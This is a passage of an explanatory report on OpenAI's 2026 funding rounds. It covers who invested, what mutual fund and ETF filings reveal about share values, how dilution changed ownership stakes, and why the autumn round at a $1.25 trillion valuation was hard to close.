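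T. Rowe Price was also a new investor in 2025. OpenAI listed it as "accounts advised by T. Rowe Price Associates, Inc.", which means the money belonged to the firm's clients, including investors in its mutual funds. A mutual fund pools many people's savings and lets them invest or withdraw money on any business day. T. Rowe Price manages $1.8 trillion, 67% of it in retirement accounts, so some people saving for retirement own a very small piece of OpenAI without having chosen it.

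T. Rowe Price has invested $28.2 billion in 321 private companies since 2007, according to *T. Rowe Price Closes Its First Dedicated Late-Stage Private Fund Above Target* (2026). That averages $88 million per company, so even a $1 billion investment in OpenAI would have been unusually large for the firm. T. Rowe Price also advises companies on preparing for an IPO and can remain a shareholder afterwards. This may be one reason OpenAI, which was expecting to go public, wanted it as a co-lead.

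Public information suggests that MGX had the longest record of investing in OpenAI among the five. It took part in the October 2024 round, according to StartupScene's *Abu Dhabi-Based MGX Participates in $6.6 Billion OpenAI Funding Round* (2024). It made what the Abu Dhabi Media Office called an "additional major investment" in the 2025 round, and bought shares from OpenAI's employees that October. MGX counted its March 2026 purchase as its fifth follow-on investment, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). If its first investment was in October 2024, these accounts do not identify two of the follow-on investments, which may have been separate payments in the 2025 round.

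### What fund filings show

Venture capital, private equity and hedge funds do not generally have to publish what they paid for shares in a private company. But American mutual funds must regularly publish their holdings and the value they give each one, including shares that have no market price.

The Fidelity Growth Company K6 Fund is a useful example. Its *Consolidated Quarterly Holdings Report* (2026) gives its positions on 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the first $110 billion. The fund owned two kinds of OpenAI shares:

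| | Class A common shares | Series A-3 preferred shares |
|---|---|---|
| Date bought | 3 September 2025 | 4 August 2025 |
| Number of shares | 5,300 | 9,442 |
| Cost | $2,279,000 | $2,897,400 |
| Cost per share | $430.00 | $306.86 |
| Value on 28 February 2026 | $3,677,670 | $6,551,804 |
| Value per share | $693.90 | $693.90 |
| Gain | 61% | 126% |

The fund had paid $5.2 million for shares that it valued at $10.2 million about six months later. The holding made up 0.04% of its $23.2 billion in net assets, compared with 15% for its Nvidia shares.

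Fidelity valued OpenAI at $693.90 a share, less than 1% above the $687.69 that Amazon had agreed to pay the day before. The fund's policy allows it to value private shares using recent investments in the same company, so it probably based the figure mainly on the new round. If so, the filing mostly reflects the price that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had accepted, and does not independently confirm that OpenAI was worth $730 billion.

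Fidelity also valued the common and preferred shares equally, so it apparently assigned little or no value to the extra protection that preferred shares usually carry. This would make sense if it expected an IPO to end that protection.

The fund bought all these shares in 2025, so they weren't part of the $122 billion round. A later filing would list any purchase in the round, with its date and cost. Adding up these entries across Fidelity's mutual funds would show how much they invested in March, but would leave out any other Fidelity clients who took part.

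T. Rowe Price's stake is harder to determine. According to the firm's *Portfolio Holdings* page, fund reports may include the value of some securities without identifying them. *Which Funds Have the Largest Stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI* (Welch, 2026) reports that the firm also does not give the research company Morningstar details of its mutual funds' individual private holdings. A figure is available for the T. Rowe Price Blue Chip Growth fund, which had about 0.69% of its assets in OpenAI in June 2026.

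Welch estimated that mutual funds had about $3.5 billion in OpenAI at the end of September, including $1.7 billion from Capital Group and $1.1 billion from Fidelity. The total is probably too low because it omits T. Rowe Price's holdings. It also covers shares bought at any time, so Fidelity's mutual funds probably spent well under $1.1 billion in March. Capital Group was not among the investors OpenAI named in March and may have bought its shares at another time.

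### The other institutions

OpenAI named 19 other institutions that took part, without giving amounts. Most belong to one of a few types.

| Type of investor | Examples | Where the money mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital and growth firms | Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital, Insight Partners | Institutions and wealthy individuals |
| Hedge funds and firms that buy both listed and private shares | Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, Altimeter, Dragoneer | Institutions and wealthy individuals |
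| Asset managers | Fidelity, BlackRock, Sands Capital, ARK Invest | Individual savers and institutions |
| Private equity | Blackstone | Institutions such as pension funds |
| State and university investors | Temasek, UC Investments | Singapore's state wealth; the University of California's pension and endowment funds |

At least seven of the 19 had also invested in the 2025 round: Blackstone, Coatue, D1, Dragoneer, Fidelity, Sequoia and Thrive. Four of the five co-leads had too. Much of the March money may therefore have come from existing shareholders who had gained, on paper, from the higher valuation.

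These investors had a reason to buy more even if they thought the price was high, because their percentage stakes would otherwise shrink. An investor who owned 1% of OpenAI before the round would have had to put in $1.22 billion, or 1% of the new money, to stay at 1%. Their decision to invest again is still better evidence of confidence than the paper gains on their older shares, because they had to pay the new price. Founders Fund and Tiger Global, which invested in 2025, were missing from OpenAI's March list of investors. They may have declined to invest again, or the list may have been incomplete.

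OpenAI made up roughly 10% of Dragoneer's funds after the firm's 2025 investment, Fortune reported, compared with less than 1% of the T. Rowe Price fund. Dragoneer's clients would therefore notice a loss if OpenAI failed, unlike most of the mutual fund's investors.

### Investors who also back OpenAI's rivals

Venture capital firms traditionally avoided investing in companies that compete directly with each other. An early investor often sits on a company's board and learns its plans, so founders did not want the same person advising a rival. Several investors in OpenAI's round have not followed this custom.

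MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, weeks before it co-led OpenAI's. According to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, MGX also joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May and a $20 billion round at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and bought more shares in Anthropic's November IPO. MGX said its Anthropic stake had gained about $20 billion by the end of the first day of trading. That is more than the investors who joined OpenAI's round in March committed in total.

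BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price also have funds that own Anthropic shares. Welch found that BlackRock's Technology Opportunities fund had more than 2.5% of its assets in Anthropic. The T. Rowe Price Blue Chip Growth fund had 0.37% of its assets in Anthropic in June, about half as much as it had in OpenAI.

Mutual funds often own shares in several companies in the same industry, and they have no board seat that would give them access to a company's secrets. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars also has to raise it from investors of this size, and few of them would agree to back only one developer. Amazon, the largest investor in OpenAI's round, is also a major backer of Anthropic.

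The old worry about confidential information is more relevant to MGX, which has made large investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Varghese reported that MGX's board considered the two companies' revenue growth at the same meeting in October 2026, while both were preparing for possible listings. Investors commonly promise to keep such information confidential, but it is hard for the same directors to forget what they know about one company when they discuss the other.

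An investment in OpenAI is therefore weaker evidence than it once was of which company the investor expects to win. The relative size of the stakes might seem more informative. Welch estimates that mutual funds had only about a quarter as much in OpenAI as in Anthropic at the end of September, which could suggest that they strongly preferred Anthropic.

The Fidelity fund's holdings show why that conclusion may be wrong. In February its Anthropic shares were worth $36.2 million, three and a half times as much as its OpenAI shares. But the fund had paid similar amounts for the two stakes, $6.6 million for Anthropic and $5.2 million for OpenAI. Most of the difference in value came from the rise in Anthropic's share price since the fund began buying in May 2024.

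### MGX and Gulf state money

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), began planning the investment firm MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. By February 2026 MGX aimed to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its founding partners were Mubadala, a $385 billion state investment fund, and the AI company G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

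MGX invests other investors' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. Its first fund closed in 2026 with $49 billion from sovereign wealth funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, thought this made MGX look more like a global asset manager than a traditional Gulf state fund. OpenAI is among the fund's 14 investments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. It is unclear how much of MGX's March investment came from this fund.

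Abu Dhabi is also a business partner of OpenAI. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman signed four agreements there in November 2026, including one involving Mubadala. The agreements cover energy, investment and the use of AI in public services, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). After the 2025 employee share sale, MGX called itself a "core partner to OpenAI" in a statement to CNBC, quoted in Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins US$6.6 Billion Share Sale Of OpenAI*.

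These connections are a reason to treat MGX differently from the other co-leads. TPG's clients want a financial return, whereas a government may also want early knowledge of a technology with military uses, or better access to it. Sheikh Tahnoon's two roles make it difficult to separate the UAE's security interests from MGX's commercial ones. There is also an ethical objection to letting an unelected government share in the profits of a company whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

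OpenAI's structure offers some protection against direct influence. The Foundation appoints the directors, so MGX's shares do not entitle it to a board seat. MGX's new stake is also small, and would be only 1.1% of OpenAI even if MGX had supplied the entire $9.5 billion that institutions and Microsoft could at most have added in March. The pension funds and other outside investors in MGX's fund give it a further reason to put returns first, although they do not choose its chairman.

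The ethical objection does not depend on whether MGX has any influence, so these protections do not answer it. OpenAI could reply that MGX's share of the profits will be small and that the money helps pay for technology that many people use. The strength of that reply depends partly on whether OpenAI could have raised the same amount elsewhere, which is hard to judge without knowing how much MGX invested.

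MGX's strongest influence may come from OpenAI's need for more money. An investor with no vote can still refuse to join the next round, and OpenAI may try to avoid upsetting one that has invested so many times. Stanciuc reported that in October 2026 MGX was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion by a group of UAE funds, which would be more than the combined total from all the institutions in the March addition. There is no public evidence that MGX has used this position to change what OpenAI does.

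## Individual investors and the ARK funds

Individuals put over $3 billion into the round by buying shares through their banks, a route OpenAI had not used before. On the day the round closed, OpenAI announced that ARK Invest, Cathie Wood's asset management firm, would add OpenAI to several exchange-traded funds. The banks sold to wealthy clients, but anyone with a brokerage account could buy the ARK funds.

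### The sale through banks

OpenAI sold the shares in a private placement, an offer to selected investors instead of the general public. The buyers were clients of three "very large banks", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). The banks were probably JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gave as examples of those involved. Friar told CNBC that OpenAI had aimed for $1 billion from individuals and raised three times as much, in the largest private placement those banks had ever done.

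The three banks had their own reasons to want the round to succeed, since they also lend to OpenAI through its $4.7 billion credit facility and could earn fees from its IPO.

A company can avoid the public registration that an IPO requires by selling privately to "accredited investors". A person usually qualifies in one of two ways:

- a net worth above $1 million, not counting their main home
- an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse or partner, and the expectation of earning as much this year

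Some finance professionals also qualify through their licences. The rule is based on the assumption that wealthy people can look after themselves or at least afford a loss, but wealth does not reliably indicate knowledge. Someone who has just inherited $2 million qualifies, while an economics teacher with modest savings who earns $80,000 a year does not.

The banks chose which clients to approach, so meeting the legal test did not entitle anyone to buy OpenAI shares. According to Wealth Professional, Friar acknowledged that only wealthy individuals could invest and said that opening investment to more people was a priority.

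### What the banks' clients may have paid

OpenAI did not announce a minimum purchase, the banks' fees or whether clients held its shares directly. The closest comparison is Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, which Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also offered to wealthy clients. Private Banker International, citing the Financial Times, reported that both banks used a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a fund or company that exists to hold a single investment. The SPV owns the shares, and each client owns part of the SPV.

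| Anthropic offer, February 2026 | Goldman Sachs | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| One-off placement fee | None | 1% |
| Management fee | 1.25% | None |
| Share of clients' profits | 17.5%, if returns reached at least 8% | None |
| Bank's role | Invested alongside its clients | Offered the investment without recommending it |
| Typical client | Average account of about $70 million | $20 million or more |

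A client who invested $1 million and sold after three years for $1.5 million would have paid Morgan Stanley $10,000. If Goldman's management fee was annual, the same client would have paid Goldman $37,500 in management fees and up to $87,500 of the profit. The banks may have set different fees for their OpenAI offers.

OpenAI's buyers probably also invested through pooled vehicles. Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *Retail Investors Gain Pre-IPO Access to OpenAI via ARK ETFs* that OpenAI had kept individuals off its shareholder list by using banks and ARK's funds. This spared it from dealing with each person separately. Investors in a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) depend on its manager to pass on information and the proceeds of any sale.

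### The ARK funds that own OpenAI

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) owns a collection of investments and has shares of its own that people buy and sell on a stock exchange. ARK bought about $240 million of OpenAI stock for three of its ETFs on 31 March, according to Parameter, a financial news site:

- ARK Innovation ETF (ARKK)
- ARK Next Generation Internet ETF (ARKW)
- ARK Blockchain & Fintech Innovation ETF (ARKF)

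Each fund put roughly 3% of its assets into OpenAI, Coinlive reported, citing Bloomberg. ARKK probably took most of the stock. It had $6.68 billion of net assets at the end of January, according to ARK Invest's *Semi Annual Shareholder Report* (2026), and 3% of that is about $200 million. At the price Amazon paid, $240 million would buy about 349,000 OpenAI shares. OpenAI listed ARK among the institutions in the round, so ARK's money was probably separate from the $3 billion that came through banks.

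ARK had owned a stake in OpenAI since 2024 through its Venture Fund, which invests mainly in private companies and does not trade on an exchange. Americans can invest as little as $500 in it. On 31 August 2026 the fund had about $1.3 billion in assets, with 5.26% of that in OpenAI, according to 金融界's *13 亿基金代币化* (2026). In June ARK also added OpenAI to a fund for investors in Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and Asia, Blesa (2026) reported.

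### How a fund that trades daily can own private shares

When someone sells shares in an ETF, another investor usually buys them, so the fund does not have to sell anything. Only large trading firms can return ETF shares to the fund itself, in exchange for assets or cash of equal value. ARK can give them listed shares or cash and keep its OpenAI stock.

An ETF can hold private shares as long as they are a small part of the fund. An SEC rule prevents ETFs and mutual funds from buying more illiquid assets if the purchase would bring such assets above 15% of the fund. An asset is illiquid if the fund does not expect to be able to sell it within seven days without significantly changing its price. OpenAI's shares would almost certainly count as illiquid, but at 3% of the fund they use a fifth of the limit.

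Withdrawals can raise the percentage even if the fund buys nothing. In the month to 17 July 2026, investors withdrew a net $1.01 billion from ARKK, leaving it with $5.96 billion, according to Pensions & Investments' *ARKK* (2026). If OpenAI had been 3% of the fund before those withdrawals and ARK sold none of it, the holding would have grown to about 3.5%, ignoring market movements. For a 3% holding to reach 15%, ARKK would have to shrink by 80%. The fund would then have to report the problem to its board and the SEC and plan how to get back under the limit, though it would not have to sell immediately.

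The large trading firms also help keep an ETF's market price close to the value of its assets, because they can profit from any gap. Other kinds of fund lack this mechanism. Barron's reported in *This Ark Fund Gives Pre-IPO Access to SpaceX and OpenAI* (2026) that Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund with a large stake in OpenAI, has traded well above the value of its assets. In a more extreme case, the Fundrise Innovation Fund rose nearly 400% in four trading days and lost most of that gain in the next four, according to Kawa's *OpenAI to be added to ARK’s ETF lineup after completing funding round*.

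### How ARK values the shares between rounds

An ETF calculates the value of its assets every business day, so ARK Invest needs a daily figure for OpenAI even when nobody has recently traded the shares. ARK values private companies internally and warns that others may value them differently. A new funding round provides a clear reference price. Between rounds, a fund manager must estimate the value from evidence such as private sales, the company's revenue and the share prices of similar listed companies.

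If OpenAI's true value fell by 20% and ARK did not change its estimate, a fund with 3% in OpenAI would overstate its total value by about 0.6%. Anyone who withdrew money at that value would receive slightly too much, at the expense of the investors who stayed.

ARK also has a small incentive to value OpenAI generously, because ARKK and ARKF charge 0.75% of their assets each year. If ARKW charges the same, overvaluing the three funds' $240 million holding by 20% would earn ARK about $360,000 a year in extra fees. A higher valuation also makes the funds' performance look better, which may be a stronger incentive.

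### What $1,000 in a fund buys

A person who puts $1,000 into an ETF with 3% in OpenAI has $30 invested in the company, or about 4% of one share at Amazon's price. If nothing else in the fund changes, a 20% rise in OpenAI's value would turn the $30 into $36 and the whole investment into $1,006. A 20% fall would reduce the investment to $994, and if OpenAI became worthless, the investor would lose $30.

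| $1,000 invested in | Amount in OpenAI | Effect of a 20% change in OpenAI | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARK ETF with 3% in OpenAI | $30 | $6 | $7.50 |
| ARK Venture Fund, at its August 2026 holding | $53 | $11 | $29 |

The yearly cost applies to the whole fund, including its other investments. Barchart, a financial data site, said the ETFs offer "direct exposure" to OpenAI, but someone who wanted $1,000 of OpenAI stock would have to put about $33,000 into one of them. The other $32,000 would go into companies they may not have wanted to own.

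### Whether individuals could sell in 2026

Investors in the ETFs could sell on any trading day, since they were selling shares in the fund and not in OpenAI.

Investors in the Venture Fund had fewer opportunities to sell. The fund buys back shares once a quarter, and 金融界 reported that investors often ask to sell more than it will buy. If investors wanted to sell 10% of the fund's shares and it offered to buy back 5%, each could typically sell only half of what they offered. In September ARK made the fund available as digital tokens on the Ethereum blockchain, which changed how the fund records ownership but did not oblige anyone to buy the tokens. Lange (2026), in *ARK Invest CEO Democratizes Access to OpenAI and Anthropic Through Blockchain Fund*, cautioned that investors might still be unable to sell when they wanted to.

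The banks' clients were in the weakest position. When they invested, the Wall Street Journal expected an IPO by the end of the year, which would eventually have let them sell on a stock exchange. Four weeks after the round closed, Rolfes (2026) moved the realistic date from late 2026 to the middle or end of 2027 in *OpenAI*, a research note for PitchBook. Altman later ruled out a 2026 listing.

A private sale would also have been difficult, at least in the spring. Ken Smythe, founder of the share-trading firm Next Round Capital, said institutions were trying to sell about $600 million of OpenAI shares and could find no buyers (Parmar, 2026, *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers*). Buyers had told the firm they had $2 billion ready for Anthropic shares. Parmar's report came out the day after OpenAI announced that individuals had bought over $3 billion of its stock.

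The lack of buyers is stronger evidence that the shares were hard to sell than that $852 billion was the wrong price. Smythe could see only part of the market, and the sellers may have been asking too much. Buyers may also have preferred new shares from OpenAI to older ones with different rights or additional fees. Still, individuals may have overpaid for shares that better-informed investors wanted to sell.

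OpenAI's employees could also sell their shares in company-run sales like that of October 2025. According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion. OpenAI does not appear to have arranged a similar sale for the banks' clients, who probably still held most of their shares in December.

### The dispute over wider access

Friar told Axios that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity included "access to the economic upside" of AI as well as to the technology. The amounts invested were too small to advance that aim much. At the round's valuation, $3 billion bought about 0.35% of OpenAI, and that stake went to people who were already wealthy. ARK's $240 million bought about 0.03%. The OpenAI Foundation, which held 26% before the round, has a far larger stake it can use to share the company's gains.

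Selling to individuals also gave OpenAI another source of money, and Friar said the company was testing demand from them ahead of a possible IPO.

A better argument for wider access is that ordinary investors miss out on companies' growth while they stay private. When ARK's Venture Fund first invested in OpenAI in April 2024, the company's most recent employee share sale had valued it at $86 billion, according to Fortune (2024). By March 2026 its pre-money valuation was more than eight times as high, although its share price rose less because it had issued new shares. Most people could have bought OpenAI shares in 2024 only through a fund like ARK's.

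The same history supports the critics, because individuals who bought in 2026 paid the higher price. The Financial Times, as summarised by Wealth Professional, warned that individuals usually buy later and at higher prices than venture capital firms, with less expertise and often weaker protection. Unlike a listed company, OpenAI does not have to publish audited accounts. Its largest investors can negotiate for information, but a client with a small stake in an SPV has little bargaining power.

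These objections apply more to the banks' clients than to ETF investors. A client could put a large sum into OpenAI alone and be unable to sell for years, though most could presumably afford the loss. ETF investors have much less at stake and can sell at any time. Their risk would grow if funds bought more private shares. At the 15% limit, someone with $1,000 in a fund could have $150 in private companies whose value they cannot check.

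An IPO would address the complaints about disclosure and selling by giving individual investors audited accounts and a market in which to sell their shares, but they may pay more than the banks' clients did in March. Friar said that OpenAI would reserve some of the IPO shares for individuals. Individuals typically receive only 5% to 10% of the shares in an IPO, according to The Standard, although SpaceX planned to offer them as much as 30%.

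## Who owned OpenAI after the round, and the share price since

The investors in the March round together bought about 14.3% of OpenAI ($122 billion divided by the $852 billion valuation). Earlier shareholders who did not invest again each saw their percentage ownership fall by about a seventh.

### Calculating each stake

When every investor pays the same price per share, the number of shares grows in proportion to the valuation. OpenAI's old shares were worth $730 billion, and all its shares after the round were worth $852 billion, so the old shares became 730 ÷ 852, or 85.7%, of the total. An owner who put in new money also received new shares. With money in billions of dollars, the formula is:

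New stake = old stake × (730 ÷ 852) + new investment ÷ 852

SoftBank's published stakes provide a check on the formula. The company owned about 11% in December 2025. By the formula, dilution reduced that to 9.4% and its $30 billion bought another 3.5%, for a total of 12.9%, close to the approximately 13% that SoftBank Group expected to own after the round.

The match is reassuring but not a strict test, because SoftBank rounded its 11%, and any starting figure between 10.5% and 11.5% gives a result that rounds to 13%. SoftBank also made its estimate in February, when the post-money valuation was $840 billion. Using that valuation gives 13.1%.

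The table applies the formula to the other large owners.

| Owner | Before the round | Old stake after dilution | Bought in the round | Estimated stake | Reported stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% | undisclosed | at least 23.1% | about 25% (June) |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% | none | 22.3% | – |
| SoftBank | 11% | 9.4% | 3.5% | 12.9% | about 13% |
| Amazon | none | none | 5.9% | 5.9% | about 5% (August) |
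| Nvidia | small, if any | – | 3.5% | about 3.5% | – |
| Employees and all others | 36% | 30.8% | up to 1.4% | about 32% | – |

The Foundation's stake was worth about $190 billion both before and after the round, but the round slightly weakened its position in a vote to remove a director. If votes are proportional to ownership, the other shareholders would need about 86% of their shares to outvote the Foundation, down from 90% before the round.

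### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that OpenAI issued no shares outside the round. If it also gave employees new shares equal to 2% of the company, the Foundation's stake would be 21.8% instead of 22.3%. OpenAI may already have counted some future employee shares in its $730 billion valuation, and issuing those would not change the table. The Foundation's warrant has no effect for now.

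Shares that OpenAI had not yet issued could explain part of the difference between Amazon's estimated 5.9% stake and the 5% reported in August. For Amazon's stake to round to 5%, OpenAI would need about 7% more shares than the formula assumes. That is a large increase in five months, so the reported "about 5%" may be imprecise.

The formula also treats all the committed money as paid. Investors normally receive shares only when they pay for them, so the earlier owners' stakes fell in steps over the following months.

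### Microsoft's investment

Microsoft was already OpenAI's largest shareholder. It would have owned 32.5% in October 2025 without dilution from OpenAI's then-recent funding rounds, according to a copy of the companies' joint statement on the website invest24. When the March round closed, OpenAI mentioned Microsoft's "continued participation" but gave no amount.

The institutions and Microsoft together supplied at most $9.5 billion. Even if Microsoft had supplied all of it, the money would have bought only 1.1% of OpenAI and raised Microsoft's stake to 24.2%. Yet Microsoft still owned about 25% on 30 June 2026.

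The payment schedule can explain the difference. By 30 June, Amazon had paid $28.7 billion and SoftBank $10 billion. Assuming Nvidia had also paid $10 billion and the March investors their full $12 billion, OpenAI had received about $61 billion. Using $791 billion ($730 billion + $61 billion) instead of $852 billion in the formula dilutes Microsoft's old 27% stake to 24.9%. If Nvidia had paid its full $30 billion, the result would be 24.3%. Microsoft's original 27% is rounded, so this calculation cannot show how much Nvidia had paid.

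Microsoft probably did not invest much in the round. Its report for the quarter that ended on 31 March put its total funding commitments to OpenAI at $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.8 billion. Three months later the total was still $13.0 billion and the amount paid had risen to $11.9 billion. A new investment of several billion dollars would have raised the total, unless Microsoft recorded it separately. It may have done so, because its accounts refer to "investments in OpenAI" and describe the main one as only part of them. Microsoft could also have used some of its existing commitment to pay for shares in the round.

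### Why dilution can produce a gain

Microsoft records its main OpenAI investment differently from SoftBank, which updates the value of its shares every quarter. Microsoft calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) at the values in OpenAI's accounts. It records the change from one quarter to the next as a gain or loss.

In a hypothetical example, Microsoft owns 30% of a company with $10 billion of net assets, so its share of them is $3 billion. New investors pay the company $20 billion for a 10% stake. Microsoft's stake falls to 27%, but the company's net assets rise to $30 billion, so Microsoft's share of them is now $8.1 billion. Microsoft records a gain of $5.1 billion even though it owns a smaller percentage.

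Microsoft recorded a gain of this type from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Microsoft's profit for the last quarter of 2025 was $38.5 billion with its OpenAI investments and $30.9 billion without them, a difference of $7.6 billion. For the nine months to 31 March, Microsoft reported a net gain of $5.9 billion before tax, after losses in the other months offset part of the gain.

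The March round did not produce another large gain for Microsoft. Microsoft recorded a loss of $19 million on OpenAI from January to March and a gain of about $0.6 billion from April to June. In its *FY27 Q1* results, which cover July to September, OpenAI added $207 million to net income. From April to September, OpenAI received at least $55 billion from Amazon and SoftBank alone, a quarter of which would be about $14 billion.

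OpenAI's losses reduce Microsoft's gain, but OpenAI would have had to lose more than $50 billion in six months to cancel out that much of the gain. IFR's forecast of more than $200 billion over four years is about half that rate. A more likely explanation is that the new investors have a liquidation preference. In the invented example, they would take their $20 billion first and leave $10 billion for the old owners. Microsoft would receive 30% of that, or $3 billion, the same as before.

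This is indirect evidence for a term that SoftBank did not state when it announced its 2026 investment. It is not conclusive, because Microsoft's own liquidation rights differ from its percentage of the shares and might also limit its claim on new money.

Microsoft's accounts are therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's share price. At the end of March, Microsoft recorded all the investments it accounts for in this general way, including its main OpenAI stake, at a combined $11.1 billion. At the round's price, its 27% of OpenAI alone was worth about $197 billion.

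### Doubts about the price in the spring

One trading firm reported that in the spring, sellers could not find buyers for about $600 million of existing OpenAI shares, less than 0.1% of the company. Lenders also objected to the valuation when SoftBank tried to borrow against its stake. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business had slowed in the first half of the year, Deutscher reported. Growth began to accelerate after OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June. An investor who turned down OpenAI shares in April because sales were slowing may have been right about sales but still missed a rise in the share price.

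### The move towards a 2027 IPO

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August Friar told staff OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He was talking about listing immediately, so the two statements are compatible.

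By December OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). The delay leaves OpenAI dependent on private investors and lenders for longer. In July The Information put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion, over five times the size of the March round. Until OpenAI lists, investors also have no daily market price and must judge the March valuation mainly by what the company can raise privately.

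### The autumn funding round

OpenAI began seeking more money in September. It presented the new round to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, but had to lower both the price and the amount.

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September | $30 billion sought | at least $1.4 trillion |
| 22 October | up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 31 October | about $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
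| 6 November | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
| 12 November | $15 billion reportedly raised | $1.25 trillion |
| 1 December | about $11 billion reportedly secured, up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI reduced the price because some investors objected to $1.4 trillion. It asked investors to sign by the end of October, but by then some had cut their commitments while AI share prices were falling, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. Falling prices may have made investors more cautious about AI companies in general, so the smaller target does not necessarily reflect a problem specific to OpenAI.

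The reported leaders were investors from the United Arab Emirates and Coatue, which had also taken part in the March round. CNBC said they were leading together, while Bloomberg said Coatue was still in talks to co-lead. OpenAI had also spoken to MGX and BlackRock. Bloomberg's sources did not say who paid the first $11 billion, which arrived in November, so the UAE investors' contribution is unknown. OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE, which would give another investor, after Amazon and Nvidia, a separate business deal with the company.

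Reports differ on how much OpenAI has raised. On 12 November CNBC reported $15 billion, a figure repeated in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In December the Financial Times put the amount secured in the first close at about $11 billion. Both figures could be right if investors had promised a further $4 billion but not yet paid it, since commitments and cash also differed in March. Alternatively, some of the later promises may have fallen through. The $11 billion figure is safer because Bloomberg's sources said investors had wired the money.

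At the beginning of December the round was still open. OpenAI had extended the deadline for investors to commit and was struggling to raise the rest of the $20 billion. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting". One adviser's clients are a small sample, but their reaction fits the round's slow progress. In March, banks had sold wealthy clients three times as many shares as OpenAI had planned.

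Investors' main concern was the valuation, followed by OpenAI's ability to raise cash, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). These concerns can reinforce each other, because investors who doubt that OpenAI can raise enough to pay for its data centres will offer less for its shares, and OpenAI must then sell more of the company to raise the same amount.

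Anthropic's IPO in November made the sale harder. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, but at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected. The lower price gave OpenAI's investors a reason to ask for a discount too. They could also now buy shares in OpenAI's closest competitor instead, and sell them on any trading day. Still, the IPO's size and valuation suggest that investors are still interested in AI developers.

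### Whether $1.25 trillion includes the new money

The $1.25 trillion is probably a pre-money valuation. CNBC reported in October that it did not include the new investment, though most later accounts gave the figure without specifying whether it did. OpenAI still expected to raise up to $30 billion at the time of CNBC's report. It could have changed the terms when it reduced the target, but there is no report that it did.

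As with the earlier rounds, the March investors' gain is the rise from the March post-money valuation to the new round's pre-money valuation. If the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, the pre-money valuation is $1.25 trillion minus that money.

| Meaning of $1.25 trillion | Value of the shares that existed after the March round | Gain since March | Value of a $30 billion investment |
|---|---|---|---|
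| Pre-money | $1,250 billion | 46.7% | $44.0 billion |
| Post-money, $11 billion raised | $1,239 billion | 45.4% | $43.6 billion |
| Post-money, $20 billion raised | $1,230 billion | 44.4% | $43.3 billion |

Whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money therefore changes the gain by about one to two percentage points. If it is pre-money, a share that Amazon bought for $687.69 would be worth about $1,009. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI first wanted, the gain would have been 64%.

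New shares issued to employees or in acquisitions affect the estimated gain per share more than the choice between pre-money and post-money valuations. If OpenAI increased its number of shares by 5% between the two rounds, each share would have gained about 40% instead of 47%. OpenAI has not published its number of shares.

### How well the autumn round tests the March price

The autumn investors bought into OpenAI at a higher price, which is better evidence of its value than an estimate by an existing shareholder. But $11 billion buys less than 1% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion. Investors who thought the price too high could stay out, which reduced the size of the round but not the reported valuation. OpenAI's difficulty in raising $20 billion suggests that it would have had to accept a lower price to sell that much stock quickly.

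OpenAI's valuation would have to fall 32%, from $1.25 trillion back to $852 billion, to wipe out the March investors' gain, assuming OpenAI issues no other new shares.

Some of the March investors' gain came from a general rise in the price of AI companies. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion at its November IPO, or about 55% (45% if the later figure includes $100 billion of new money). OpenAI's increase since March is similar, at about 47%, so the March investors do not appear to have bought at an unusually low price.

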